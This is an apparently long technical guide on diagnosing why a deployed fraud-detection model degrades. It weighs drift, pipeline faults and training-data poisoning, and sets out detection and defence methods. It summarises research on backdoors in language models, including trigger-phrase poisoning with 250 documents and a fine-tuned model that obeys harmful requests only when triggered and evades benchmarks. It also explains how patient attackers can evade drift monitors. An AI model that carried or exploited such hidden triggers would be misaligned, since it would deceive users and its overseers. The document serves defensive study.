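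The way small steps add up does carry over. In the earlier example, the share of the bank's payments above €100 rose from 20% to 30%. If an attacker instead raised that share by a twentieth of its value each week, to 21%, then 22.05%, and so on, it would be about 29.5% after eight weeks. If the bank compared each week only with the week before, the PSI would never reach 0.001. If it compared the payments after eight weeks with those from when the share was 20%, the PSI would be about 0.05. Whether the bank can see the change therefore depends partly on whether its reference window is fixed or moves.

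### Why some attackers hurry

Other attackers are not patient, and the agencies' rule has some support from practice. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which learned partly from users' reports. Some of the most advanced groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let such messages through. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many false reports there were or whether any of the attempts succeeded.

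Bursztein also describes a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. He classifies this attack on the feedback that a ranking system uses as data poisoning.

Attackers have good reasons to hurry. They may expect to lose their accounts or stolen cards soon. If old data stops influencing the model, as it does at the bank, a slow attacker also has to keep replacing the planted records. A slow attack makes more sense for an attacker, such as an insider, who has stable access and one valuable target.

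But these cases can't show what proportion of poisoning is abrupt. Google could count the large campaigns because they were large enough to notice. If other spammers were feeding the filter a few false reports a day from thousands of accounts, Google might never have counted them. For the same reason, any collection of discovered attacks probably overstates how often poisoning is abrupt.

Abrupt attacks also tend to come when other causes could explain the change. According to Bursztein, the launch of a product or feature often sets off new attacks, as does a rise in what an attack can earn. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in 2017, for instance, criminals rushed to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying. A launch or a price rise changes the behaviour of honest customers too. If the bank launches a new kind of card and its payment data change sharply the next day, new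 customers, a fault in the new software and an attacker testing the card would explain the timing about equally well.

A sudden, malicious change may not be poisoning. The wave of low-value fraud in the Coinbase data was abrupt and hostile, but nothing in the account suggests that the thieves were trying to corrupt the training data. An operator who treated the wave as poisoning and stopped retraining would have kept the model from learning about it.

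### Backdoors that leave no change to measure

The rule only works when there is a visible change, and a backdoor may not cause one until the attacker uses it. Striking evidence comes from large language models, which learn to predict text from large collections of documents, many of them taken from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, examines how many poisoned documents an attacker would need.

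The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Larger models received more text, as is usual, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also tried some variations in the amount of clean text and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models in total.

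Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish.

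The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data hardly mattered within the range tested.

An input monitor would almost certainly miss a share that small. Accuracy tests can miss the poisoning because ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. The model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison. It also mostly behaved normally when they tried triggers that only resembled the right one, so a tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly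 would probably have found nothing.

The same arithmetic applies at the bank, whatever kind of model it uses. Suppose it handles 70,000 payments a day and misjudges 2% of them. If a thief uses a backdoor to make seven fraudulent payments a day and the model misses them all, the measured error rate rises from 2% to 2.01%, assuming cardholders report every one. Nobody would notice that rise on a chart, whether it happened in a day or over a year.

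When a model's first training data is already poisoned, the operator has no clean period to compare against, because even the earliest measurements come from a poisoned model. If the model's behaviour later changes suddenly, the date of the change shows when the attacker started using the trigger, which could be months or years after the poisoning.

Anthropic's summary of the study restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and more complicated behaviour may take more documents. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study also did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting text on the web to controlling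 a finished product. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and a fraud model trained on tables of payments is a very different system. So 250 documents is not a general estimate of what an attacker needs. But the point about averages still holds, because a test set without the trigger cannot measure what the trigger does.

### How far abruptness should change the diagnosis

Poisoning may cause only a minority of abrupt changes, even if it is usually abrupt. The operator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the speed of a change should alter their beliefs about its cause, given how common each cause is and how often it acts abruptly.

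Take some invented figures for a bank that attackers rarely try to poison. Of every 100 alerts, drift causes 60, faults cause 37 and poisoning causes 3. The change is abrupt in 10% of the drift cases, 90% of the faults and 70% of the poisonings. For 1,000 alerts, this gives:

| Cause | Alerts | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Fault | 370 | 333 | 37 |
| Poisoning | 30 | 21 | 9 |
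| Total | 1,000 | 414 | 586 |

Before looking at the speed of the change, the bank should put the probability of poisoning at 3%. If the change is abrupt, that probability rises only to about 5%, because poisoning causes 21 of the 414 abrupt alerts. The probability of a fault rises from 37% to 80%. If the change is gradual, the probability of poisoning falls to 9/586, or about 1.5%. At least on these figures, the agencies' rule adjusts the probability in the right direction, but the adjustment is small, and an abrupt change is still about sixteen times as likely to be a fault as an attack.

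Poisoning is abrupt 70% of the time, while the other two causes together are abrupt in 393 of 970 cases, or about 41%. An abrupt change therefore multiplies the odds of poisoning by a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.41, or about 1.7, which is weak evidence. It would still be weak if every attacker acted suddenly, because poisoning would then account for only 30 of 423 abrupt alerts, or about 7%.

The rule works much better once the bank has ruled out a fault. If it can do so with certainty, 60 cases of drift and 21 of poisoning remain among the abrupt alerts, so the probability of poisoning is about 26%. In this example, speed distinguishes poisoning from drift fairly well, because poisoning is seven times as likely to be abrupt, but it hardly distinguishes poisoning from a fault. When a change is abrupt, it makes sense to check first for broken feeds, changed units and recent software releases,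 because these are the most likely causes and ruling them out makes the remaining evidence more informative.

The results are very different for a system that attackers target often, such as a large email service's spam filter. Suppose that drift causes 40 of every 100 alerts, faults cause 30 and poisoning causes 30, and that the proportion of abrupt changes for each cause is the same as before. Of the 100 alerts, 52 are abrupt, and poisoning causes 21 of those, or about 40%. Poisoning causes 9 of the 48 gradual alerts, or about 19%.

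A gradual change in the often-targeted system is more likely to be poisoning than an abrupt change at the bank, because how often attackers try matters more here than how suddenly the data changed.

Attackers can also read the guidance. If they learn that operators treat gradual change as harmless, some will slow down. Suppose that only 20% of the poisonings in the often-targeted system are now abrupt:

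| System | Poisonings that are abrupt | Probability of poisoning if the change is abrupt | Probability if it is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely targeted | 70% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Often targeted | 70% | 40% | 19% |
| Often targeted, patient attackers | 20% | 16% | 38% |

When attackers are patient, the rule is misleading, because a gradual change is more than twice as likely to be poisoning as an abrupt one. An abrupt change is evidence of poisoning only if poisoning is abrupt more often than the other causes combined. At the bank, the other causes are abrupt about 41% of the time, so the rule fails there if fewer than 41% of attacks are abrupt. Better data feeds have fewer abrupt faults, which lowers this threshold. The share of attacks that are abrupt is the least stable figure in the calculation, because attackers react to the operator's rule, while natural drift and faults don't.

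### What is known about real base rates

A calculation like this needs a realistic figure for how often poisoning causes an alert, and the evidence here falls well short of one. Bursztein reports that Google regularly saw spammers try to corrupt Gmail's filter, with four campaigns in one winter, so a very attractive target can face frequent attempts. Converting that count into a share of alerts would require knowing how many alerts Google had from drift and faults in the same months. The count is also old, and it covers attempts, which may have had little effect on the filter.

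Other figures concern how easy poisoning would be. The NSA and its partners cite research on large public datasets that consist of links to images on the web. When the owner of a linked website lets its domain expire, anyone can buy the domain and replace the images. Buying enough domains to poison such a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Another method exploits Wikipedia's practice of publishing copies of its text at known times. An attacker who edits pages just before a copy is made could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia before volunteers undo the edits. These figures are a good reason to take the threat seriously, but they don't show how common such attacks are.

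Huyen reports two figures for ordinary failures, both above 60%, which suggests that the bank's 37% for faults may be too low. If so, an abrupt change is even weaker evidence of poisoning than the example implies.

An operator can collect better numbers by recording the confirmed cause of every alert and how quickly the change appeared. When poisoning is rare, this takes many alerts. Suppose the bank fully investigates 100 alerts and finds no poisoning. If the true share were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is only just enough to count against the figure in the example. This calculation also holds only if the investigators would have recognised every attack. They may have recorded slow poisoning as drift, and a backdoor that nobody has used yet would not have caused an alert.

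## Comparing old and new models on trusted data

At the bank, an abrupt change raised the probability of poisoning only from 3% to about 5%. The bank can get much stronger evidence by running an old and a new version of the model on recent payments whose labels an attacker could not influence. If the old version still classifies them well and the new one doesn't, an update probably caused the problem, not a change in fraud.

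### Two models and two test sets

The test compares the current model with a frozen model, an earlier version the bank has kept unchanged since before the suspect data arrived. Both models classify two trusted sets of payments. The bank obtained the features and labels in these sets independently of the suspect feed and has protected them from change. The old set predates the suspect data, and the fresh set contains recent payments.

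Suppose each set holds 500 frauds and 500 genuine payments, so that missed frauds clearly lower the accuracy. The bank runs the fresh set twice, once with features recomputed from the original payment messages and once with the features the live system logged. The accuracies below are invented percentages.

| What happened | Model | Old set | Fresh set, recomputed features | Fresh set, logged features |
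|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | Frozen | 94 | 86 | 86 |
| Concept drift | Current | 91 | 93 | 93 |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Frozen | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Current | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Fault at prediction time | Frozen | 94 | 94 | 85 |
| Fault at prediction time | Current | 94 | 94 | 85 |
| Backdoor | Frozen | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Backdoor | Current | 94 | 94 | 94 |

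Under concept drift, the frozen model still scores 94% on the old set because neither the model nor those payments have changed. It scores only 86% on the fresh set because some patterns now mean something different. For example, a gang has started using gift-card purchases for fraud. The current model has learned the new meaning and scores 93% on the fresh set. It loses three points on the old set, where the same purchases were harmless, which is normal when a model adapts. Until labelled examples of the new fraud reach the training set, however, both models will score about 94% on the old set and 86% on the fresh set.

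After poisoning, the frozen model scores 94% on both sets, so the old relation between features and fraud still holds. The current model does worse on both because it has learned a relation from the planted records that held in neither period. On fresh payments, the current model does better than the frozen one after concept drift but worse after poisoning.

With a fault at prediction time, both models are sound but the live system gives them wrong values. Recomputing the features is essential here because such a fault can look like concept drift, as Leest and colleagues point out. After the failed join in their music-streaming example, many subscribers with a recorded activity of zero are still active and unlikely to leave. Recorded activity therefore no longer relates to leaving as it did before, although real activity still does. If the bank tested the models only on the logged features,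 it would see the frozen model fall from 94% to 85% and might conclude that fraud had changed.

If the bank suspects a particular fault, it can also reproduce that fault on the old set without needing fresh labels. For example, it could multiply some amounts by 100 and see whether accuracy falls to about 85%. Leest and colleagues use the same idea in their method. They recreate the observed faults and population change on old labelled data, then estimate how much accuracy each repair would recover.

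*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) gives an illustrative case of a weaker version of this check. A subscription service's offers to customers at risk of leaving rise by 22% in a week, and recorded user activity has dropped. The team reruns the model on a data snapshot from before a software rollout, gets normal scores, and concludes that the rollout damaged the data. But the old snapshot would also give normal scores if users had really become less active since then, so the conclusion depends on the team's earlier checks for outside causes. Recomputing the same week's features from an independent source would have been a more direct test.

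A backdoor leaves every score at 94% because neither set contains the trigger, so good results on trusted data do not rule one out. If the bank suspects that a particular mark is the trigger, it can add the mark to known frauds and check whether only the current model starts to classify them as legitimate. A mark that is close to the real trigger but not identical may not reveal the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with language models.

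### Dividing a loss between inputs and concepts

The frozen model's fall from 94% to 86% could also come from data drift. Suppose the model classifies 96% of ordinary purchases correctly and 76% of gift-card purchases. If gift cards make up a tenth of the old set, its accuracy is 0.9 · 96 + 0.1 · 76 = 94%. If they make up half of the fresh set, its accuracy is 0.5 · 96 + 0.5 · 76 = 86%, even though its accuracy on each kind of purchase is the same as before. Under concept drift, the mix might stay the same while accuracy on each kind falls by eight points, which also gives 86%.

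The bank can compare accuracy within each kind of purchase when there are only two kinds, but when payments have dozens of features, few new ones exactly match an old one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) solves this by comparing the two periods on the kinds of record that are common in both. The method is to train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones by their features, then give each record more weight the more it looks like records from the other period. After weighting, both samples have roughly the same mix of features.

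Let E_old and E_new be the model's error rates in the two periods, and S_old and S_new its error rates on the weighted samples. The total loss splits into three parts:

E_new − E_old = (S_old − E_old) + (S_new − S_old) + (E_new − S_new)

The middle part compares the same mix of inputs in both periods, so it measures concept drift. The outer parts measure data drift. S_old − E_old is large if difficult but familiar cases have become more common, and E_new − S_new is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

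Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Of the loss of about 8.4 points before rounding, their method attributed 6.3 to a changed relation between features and employment, and 0.8 and 1.4 to the two kinds of input change, each with a standard error of about one point. The researchers knew the true cause because they had left education out of the model. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people who looked alike on the other features had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

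This is good evidence that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The method needs some overlap between the old and new inputs, and it doesn't apply directly to F1, which is not an average over individual records.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a loss more finely. An analyst first draws a causal graph, which states which variables influence which others. The method estimates the loss for every combination of changed links in the graph, then averages how much each link adds. This average is the link's Shapley value, a standard way to share a total among joint contributors. The researchers moved a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from hospitals in the Midwest of the United States to hospitals in the South. They attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in patients' ages, which they had deliberately enlarged. The attribution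 depends on the graph, and Zhang and colleagues show that the same loss can have different causes depending on whether the features influence the outcome or the outcome influences the features.

Lenders face a similar problem when their mix of customers changes. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, uses the KS statistic to measure how well a credit score separates borrowers who repay from those who don't. In a simulation, the shares of two customer groups changed from 70:30 to 30:70, and the statistic fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. The score still separated borrowers as well as before within each group, and reweighting the old sample to match the new mix left a relative fall of only 1.5%. Wang's procedure checks whether chance explains a fall, then a changed mix of customers, then changed inputs, and treats any large loss that remains as a sign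 that the model has deteriorated.

None of these methods can detect an attack. If the bank used them on logged features and default labels, a failed join or a batch of flipped labels could look like concept drift. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the reasons the relation between inputs and outcomes may change. The bank should therefore run the decomposition on the frozen model, with recomputed features and trusted labels.

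### Causes that give the same pattern

The four-way test can show that an update damaged the model, but it can't show whether the damage was deliberate. A missing file of customer disputes, for example, could lower the current model's scores on both trusted sets just as an attack on the labels would. To tell an accident from an attack, the bank has to find out where the bad records came from.

The training records may not be the cause either. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how replacing a model affects accuracy on old data, warns that a large difference between the two models can come from unstable training or overly aggressive settings. The bank can check this by training a new model on the frozen model's original data with today's software and settings. If that model also scores about 94%, the newer records are the likely cause.

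Anjidani and colleagues also explain why a fall on the old set alone is weak evidence of poisoning. If a hospital's model learns from images taken by another hospital's new scanners, it may get worse at reading images from the old scanners, even though the signs of disease are the same. Part of their analysis follows the four-way table. It first compares the frozen model's results on the old and fresh sets, which measures the effect of the data, and then compares the frozen and current models on the fresh set, which measures the effect of the update. In the drift example, accuracy goes from 94% to 86% and then up to 93%. In the poisoning example, it stays at 94% and then drops to 87%. The update changes accuracy by seven points in both cases, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. Their bound uses only absolute sizes and assumes the relation between inputs and outcomes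 is stable, so it cannot serve as a test for poisoning.

Evasion gives nearly the same numbers as concept drift, because the frozen model misses the new trick and the current model catches it once the bank has correctly labelled enough examples. Both need the same update, so confusing them does little harm at first. But thieves may respond to the update, unlike customers who have merely changed their habits.

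Drift and poisoning can also happen together. Suppose drift has the same effect as in the table, and poisoning takes a further six points off the current model on both sets. The frozen model then scores 94% on the old set and 86% on fresh payments, while the current model scores 85% and 87%. The models are almost equal on fresh payments, so retraining seems only to have failed to help. The current model's nine-point deficit on the old set suggests poisoning, but training on a narrower mix of payments could also cause it. To find out which, the bank could train another model on recent payments that it has labelled independently, and test it on others it has held back. If that model scores about 93%, the bank can learn the new patterns from true labels, and something is wrong with its usual training records. This would take many more labels than comparing the frozen and current models.

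### Drawing and protecting the trusted sets

The fresh set has to come from a source independent of the suspect feed, such as the card network's payment messages. The bank should draw it at random after the payments are made, so that nobody can predict which ones it will contain. It must also include payments that the model scored as safe, because the frauds the model missed are among them.

Fraud is so rare that a simple random sample of 1,000 payments would contain about two frauds, and the bank would have to check 250,000 payments to find 500. It can check fewer by sampling a larger share of the risky-looking payments and a smaller share of the rest, then correcting for the difference. If it checks one in 1,000 low-scoring payments, each fraud it finds there counts as 1,000, so a single discovery can change the estimate a lot. The uncertainty is therefore larger than for the balanced sets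 in the example. The bank should check a larger share of payments that either model scores as risky. If it used only the current model's scores, it would check very few of the payments that a poisoned model wrongly scores as low-risk.

The usual phone call to the cardholder does not produce an independent label if the cardholder is the attacker. Whoever labels the payment should also look at other evidence, such as the delivery address or the merchant's history, without seeing the model's score or the existing label.

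Neither set should enter the training data. If the frozen model had trained on the old set, its 94% there would be too high, and a lower score on the fresh set could look like drift. The bank should store the original payment messages with their labels, let very few people change them, and keep a cryptographic hash of the file elsewhere. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so the bank can use it later to check for edits.

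Investigators may need weeks to build such a set. Labeling 1,000 payments at 20 a day takes 50 days, which is too slow once an alarm has gone off. If the bank labels a small random sample every day, it will already have an old set and most of a fresh one when it needs them.

### How large a difference has to be

A small test set can produce misleading differences. With n labels and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

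√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 1,000 labels and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 · 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The measured accuracy would fall within about two points of the true accuracy 95% of the time, so the current model's scores of 88% and 87% in the poisoning example are effectively the same. For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends that operators of medical AI treat every before-and-after comparison as a formal statistical test.

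Testing both models on the same payments measures the difference between them more precisely than testing each on a separate sample, because only the payments on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the frozen model scores 94% on the fresh set of 1,000 payments and the current model scores 87%. If only the frozen model is right on 80 payments and only the current model is right on 10, the difference is seven points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 payments for each model, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

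In another of Wang's simulations, the KS statistic fell by 20.5%, just past the limit of 20%. Wang then redrew the sample 1,000 times to see how much the result varied. The plausible range included drops above and below 20%, so under the procedure, the model needed closer monitoring but not yet an investigation.

The two models also need comparable decision thresholds. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated and a non-updated model for detecting toxic comments. On a new and much harder dataset, the update raised accuracy by 4.4 points (95% interval 3.5 to 5.3) and recall from 71% to 85%. But the paper set the old model's threshold on the old data and the updated model's on new data, so some of the gain may come from the different thresholds. It also tested both models only on the new data, so the results don't show whether the update made the model worse on the old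 data.

### Splitting the results by group

Overall accuracy can barely change even when a model gets much worse on a small group. Suppose an attacker poisons the model to protect one merchant, which accounts for 10 of the 1,000 test payments. If accuracy on that merchant's payments falls from 94% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only about half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error. Measuring accuracy on that merchant's payments separately would probably reveal the fall, though ten payments give only a rough estimate.

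The bank should also report accuracy separately for frauds and genuine payments. The current model's 88% on the old set could mean that it still passes 94% of genuine payments but catches only 82% of frauds. This would suggest that it has learned from frauds mislabeled as genuine. If it caught as many frauds as before but raised more false alarms, false disputes would be a more likely explanation.

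Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, took a model that predicted which patients would need to return after discharge and moved it from one hospital to another. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. Their method identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for changes in both inputs and outcomes. They then found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the input change no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group the test could detect. If they hadn't investigated, the hospital might have retrained the model to fit a mistake in its data.

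Singh and colleagues also found that retraining a model for a whole population can harm some people. They trained a model on Nebraska data to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana. Retraining it for the whole population improved overall performance, but the retrained model did poorly in one subgroup. A version they updated only for the affected group and the relevant features appeared to do better there, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

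Splitting the results creates a risk of false alarms. If the bank tests 100 merchants at the 5% level, about five will appear to have a problem even if nothing is wrong. Singh and colleagues avoid this by using one part of the data to find a suspicious group and another part to test it. The bank could do the same by labelling a new sample from any merchant that looks bad in the first test.

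## Tracing a change to its source

Once the comparison with a frozen model points to a bad update, the bank has to find out which records are wrong and how they got into the training set. It can start with its own recent changes, which are quick to check. It can then work out which features, labels and dates are affected, and group the affected records by origin. The access logs and file hashes can come last, because they are easier to search once the list of suspect records is short. If there are signs of a break-in, the bank should search the logs first. In either case, it should copy the data and logs before anyone repairs anything.

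### Changes to code, schemas and suppliers

The bank first lists every software release, schema change and supplier notice from the days before the data changed. A match in time is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can happen by chance. If the bank makes 12 changes a day at random times, there is about a 22% chance of at least one in any given half-hour. Even if every fault appeared within half an hour of the change that caused it, finding a change in the half-hour before the data changed would multiply the odds of a fault by only about 4.5.

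Replaying the data is a much better test. The bank runs the same original payment messages through the software versions from before and after the release and compares the resulting features. If only the new version turns €3 into 300, the release explains the change. If both versions give the same features, the bank can rule that release out. It can't run a supplier's software, but it can ask the supplier to resend an old day's file and compare the two copies.

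If a release explains the change, the cause is usually a fault, though an employee could have written the error on purpose. The bank can check whether a colleague reviewed the code and whether the code does anything its description leaves out. If no release explains the change, drift and poisoning both become more likely, but a supplier may also have changed something without announcing it.

### Which features, labels and dates moved

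If every feature from one supplier changes at the start of the same hour, that supplier's feed is the likely cause. When customers change their habits, several features usually change in ways that fit together, such as larger purchases at more expensive shops. If only the labels have changed, the cause could be a new kind of fraud, a missing file of disputes or false answers from cardholders. These patterns are only a guide, because a sale that opens at midnight also changes real behaviour on the hour, and an attacker who has broken into one supplier would change only that supplier's features.

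Checking one feature at a time can also miss a broken feature. Suppose the rows in a supplier's file shift by one, so that each payment gets the device type of another customer's payment. The share of each device type stays the same, so PSI and KS detect nothing, but the devices no longer match the customers' histories.

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, look for such changes with a conditional test. For each feature xⱼ, they compare how it depends on all the other features, x₋ⱼ, in the old data, p, and in the new data, q. If nothing has changed, then

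q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

Their fastest version fits a probability model to each window and calculates how steeply the log-probability rises or falls as xⱼ changes. Since p(x) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) · p(x₋ⱼ), and the second factor does not depend on xⱼ,

∂ log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) / ∂xⱼ = ∂ log p(x) / ∂xⱼ

The slopes of log p(x) therefore give the result for every feature at once. The test statistic for a feature is the average squared difference between its old and new slopes. To find out how large this statistic can get by chance, the researchers pool the two windows and repeatedly draw pairs of random samples from the pool.

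They simulated 25 sensors and an attacker who controls one of them and shuffles its readings, which keeps the sensor's distribution intact. The results depended on mutual information, a measure of how well the other sensors predict the attacked one. At 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.57, if they used natural logarithms), the method detected the attack and named the right sensor 96% of the time. At 0.05 (about 0.31) it succeeded 55% of the time, and at 0.01 (about 0.14) only 13%. A KS test on each sensor's own distribution found almost none of the attacks at any level.

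When one feature stops depending on the others, their relation to it changes too, so several features can look suspicious. Kulinski and colleagues chose the feature with the largest test statistic. This can't identify the broken feature if two features depend only on each other, and equally. The method also did worse when three sensors were under attack, even though the researchers set it to flag three. At a mutual information of 0.2, it found about 80% of the attacked sensors in three network layouts but only 50% in the fourth.

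Natural drift is a more serious problem. The researchers repeated the single-sensor attack on real readings of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths. With the readings in their original order, the basic test always reported a change, whether or not there was an attack. When they raised the threshold to allow for ordinary changes over time, the test detected 9% of the attacks in the energy data, 2% in the gas data and none in the COVID-19 data. After they shuffled the records, which removed the natural drift, it detected 96%, 100% and 83%. The bank can therefore trust this method most when little else is changing.

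*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) describes a later approach, DF-Locate. It trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, locates the change by finding which features the classifier relies on most, and repeats the process.

Finding the changed feature does not show that anyone attacked it. The shuffled readings in the simulation represent an attack, but a misaligned file from a supplier would produce the same kind of data by accident.

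### Grouping the affected records

The bank can now group the suspect records by account, device, merchant, supplier and labeller, and compare each group's share with its usual share. Suppose accounts less than 30 days old make 4% of ordinary payments but 60% of the suspect ones, which is 15 times their usual share. A fault in the amount field would not normally depend on account age, so this is evidence against such a fault. The pattern could come from an attacker who needed to open new accounts, but it could also come from new customers.

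Most suspicious findings have a similar problem:

| Finding | How drift could cause it | How a fault could cause it | How an attacker could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect records come mostly from new accounts | A campaign brings in new customers | The sign-up software fills in a field wrongly | The attacker opens accounts to plant payments |
| Labels contradict an independent review | Customers overlook a new kind of fraud | The file of disputes fails to arrive | Cardholders or labellers give false answers |
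| Many records are nearly identical | A popular subscription renews on one day | A system sends the same payments twice | A script fills in one template |
| The change benefits one merchant | The merchant improves its own fraud checks | Wrong merchant codes assign its frauds to others | The attacker poisons the model to protect it |
| Records arrive just before the bank copies its training data | Shops submit payments at closing time | A delayed job sends a backlog | The attacker leaves no time for review |
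| Stored data changes without an authorised change | Drift does not alter stored records | An engineer repairs a file and forgets to record it | An intruder or insider edits the file |

Checking for shared devices or bank accounts can often separate these explanations. Customers from a marketing campaign should have different devices and bank accounts. A few accounts on one phone may belong to a family or a small business, but a campaign is a poor explanation for hundreds of new accounts that share three phones.

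Suppose an independent reviewer finds 12 frauds among 200 payments that the bank labelled genuine. The bank can look up those 12 in its customer-service system. If the cardholders disputed the payments and the disputes never reached the training set, the cause is probably a fault in the data pipeline. If the cardholders confirmed the payments but the goods went to a stranger, somebody may have lied, although the goods may also have been gifts. A second reviewer should check the cases, since the first may have made a mistake.

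When records are nearly identical, a repeated payment reference suggests that a system sent the same payment twice, while regular monthly dates suggest a subscription. A search for exact copies can miss duplicates. The NSA and its partners warn that unintended duplicates may differ slightly in formatting or abbreviations, and an attacker's script can vary each amount by a few cents.

A merchant's gain after an update is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because every update improves one merchant's scores more than any other's. The bank should check whether the same merchant gains again at the next update and then label a fresh sample of that merchant's payments. Hammoudeh (2023) describes a defence that tries to identify the target of a poisoning or backdoor attack directly, and tests it on speech, text and images.

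Suspicious timing is easier to test because the bank controls its own schedule. If the bank starts training at a different hour and the suspicious records shift to match, whoever sends them is probably following the schedule. The bank should first check that none of its own jobs run just before training. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that publish copies of public data to randomise the order of copying or hold edits for review, so that an attacker has to keep false data in place for longer.

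Several findings may share one innocent cause. If the bank launches a student card with a discount on a €4.99 music subscription, it will see new accounts, near-identical payments and one merchant that benefits. In the earlier example, an abrupt change had a 26% chance of being poisoning once the bank had ruled out a fault. Suppose each of these three findings is five times as likely under poisoning as under drift. Treating them as independent raises the probability of poisoning to 98%, but if they all follow from one event and count as a single finding, it rises only to 64%.

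### Training with and without a group

The bank can test whether a suspect group harms the model by training it with and without that group's records. This idea began with single records, in research on attacks against spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the 2008 attack works even with access to only 1% of the training messages. One defence from this research, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), measures how training on each record affects accuracy on a trusted set and rejects records that lower it.

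A single record usually has too little effect to measure, and RONI needs at least one training run for each. The bank's 60-day window holds 4.2 million payments, so at a minute per run the test would take eight years. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes testing records in groups that share the same provenance, or origin. Testing 500 groups would take just over eight hours. In one of the paper's examples, card fraud, an attacker can misreport payments but can't change which account they belong to.

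They compared this with an improved version of RONI on artificial data with two classes. Each device supplied 50 records. The table gives the final model's average accuracy in percent.

| Compromised devices | No defence | Improved RONI | Testing by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
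| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

Testing by device helped a lot when 20% or 30% of the devices were compromised, though the model was still far less accurate than it was with all the poison removed. When only 10% were compromised, testing by device did worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that wrongly removing a large group does substantial harm. The method also needs enough trusted records. In another experiment with the same attack, it needed at least 120 to do better than no defence and about 280 to come close to removing all the poison.

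These results probably overstate how well the method works, because every compromised device sent only poison and every honest device sent only true records. At the bank, an attacker can mix planted payments with ordinary ones and can also spread them across many accounts. If 10,000 planted payments come from 1,000 accounts, removing one account removes only ten of them, and the test is nearly as weak as RONI. The bank would have to group the accounts by something they share, such as a device or a merchant, and it may not know what that is. If a thief has taken over honest customers' accounts, removing a group also removes genuine payments.

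The trusted set also has to be recent. If the bank tests on payments from before a real change in fraud, records of the new fraud will seem to harm the model, and the bank will throw out the examples it most needs. Like the comparison with a frozen model, this method can't find a backdoor unless the trusted set contains the trigger.

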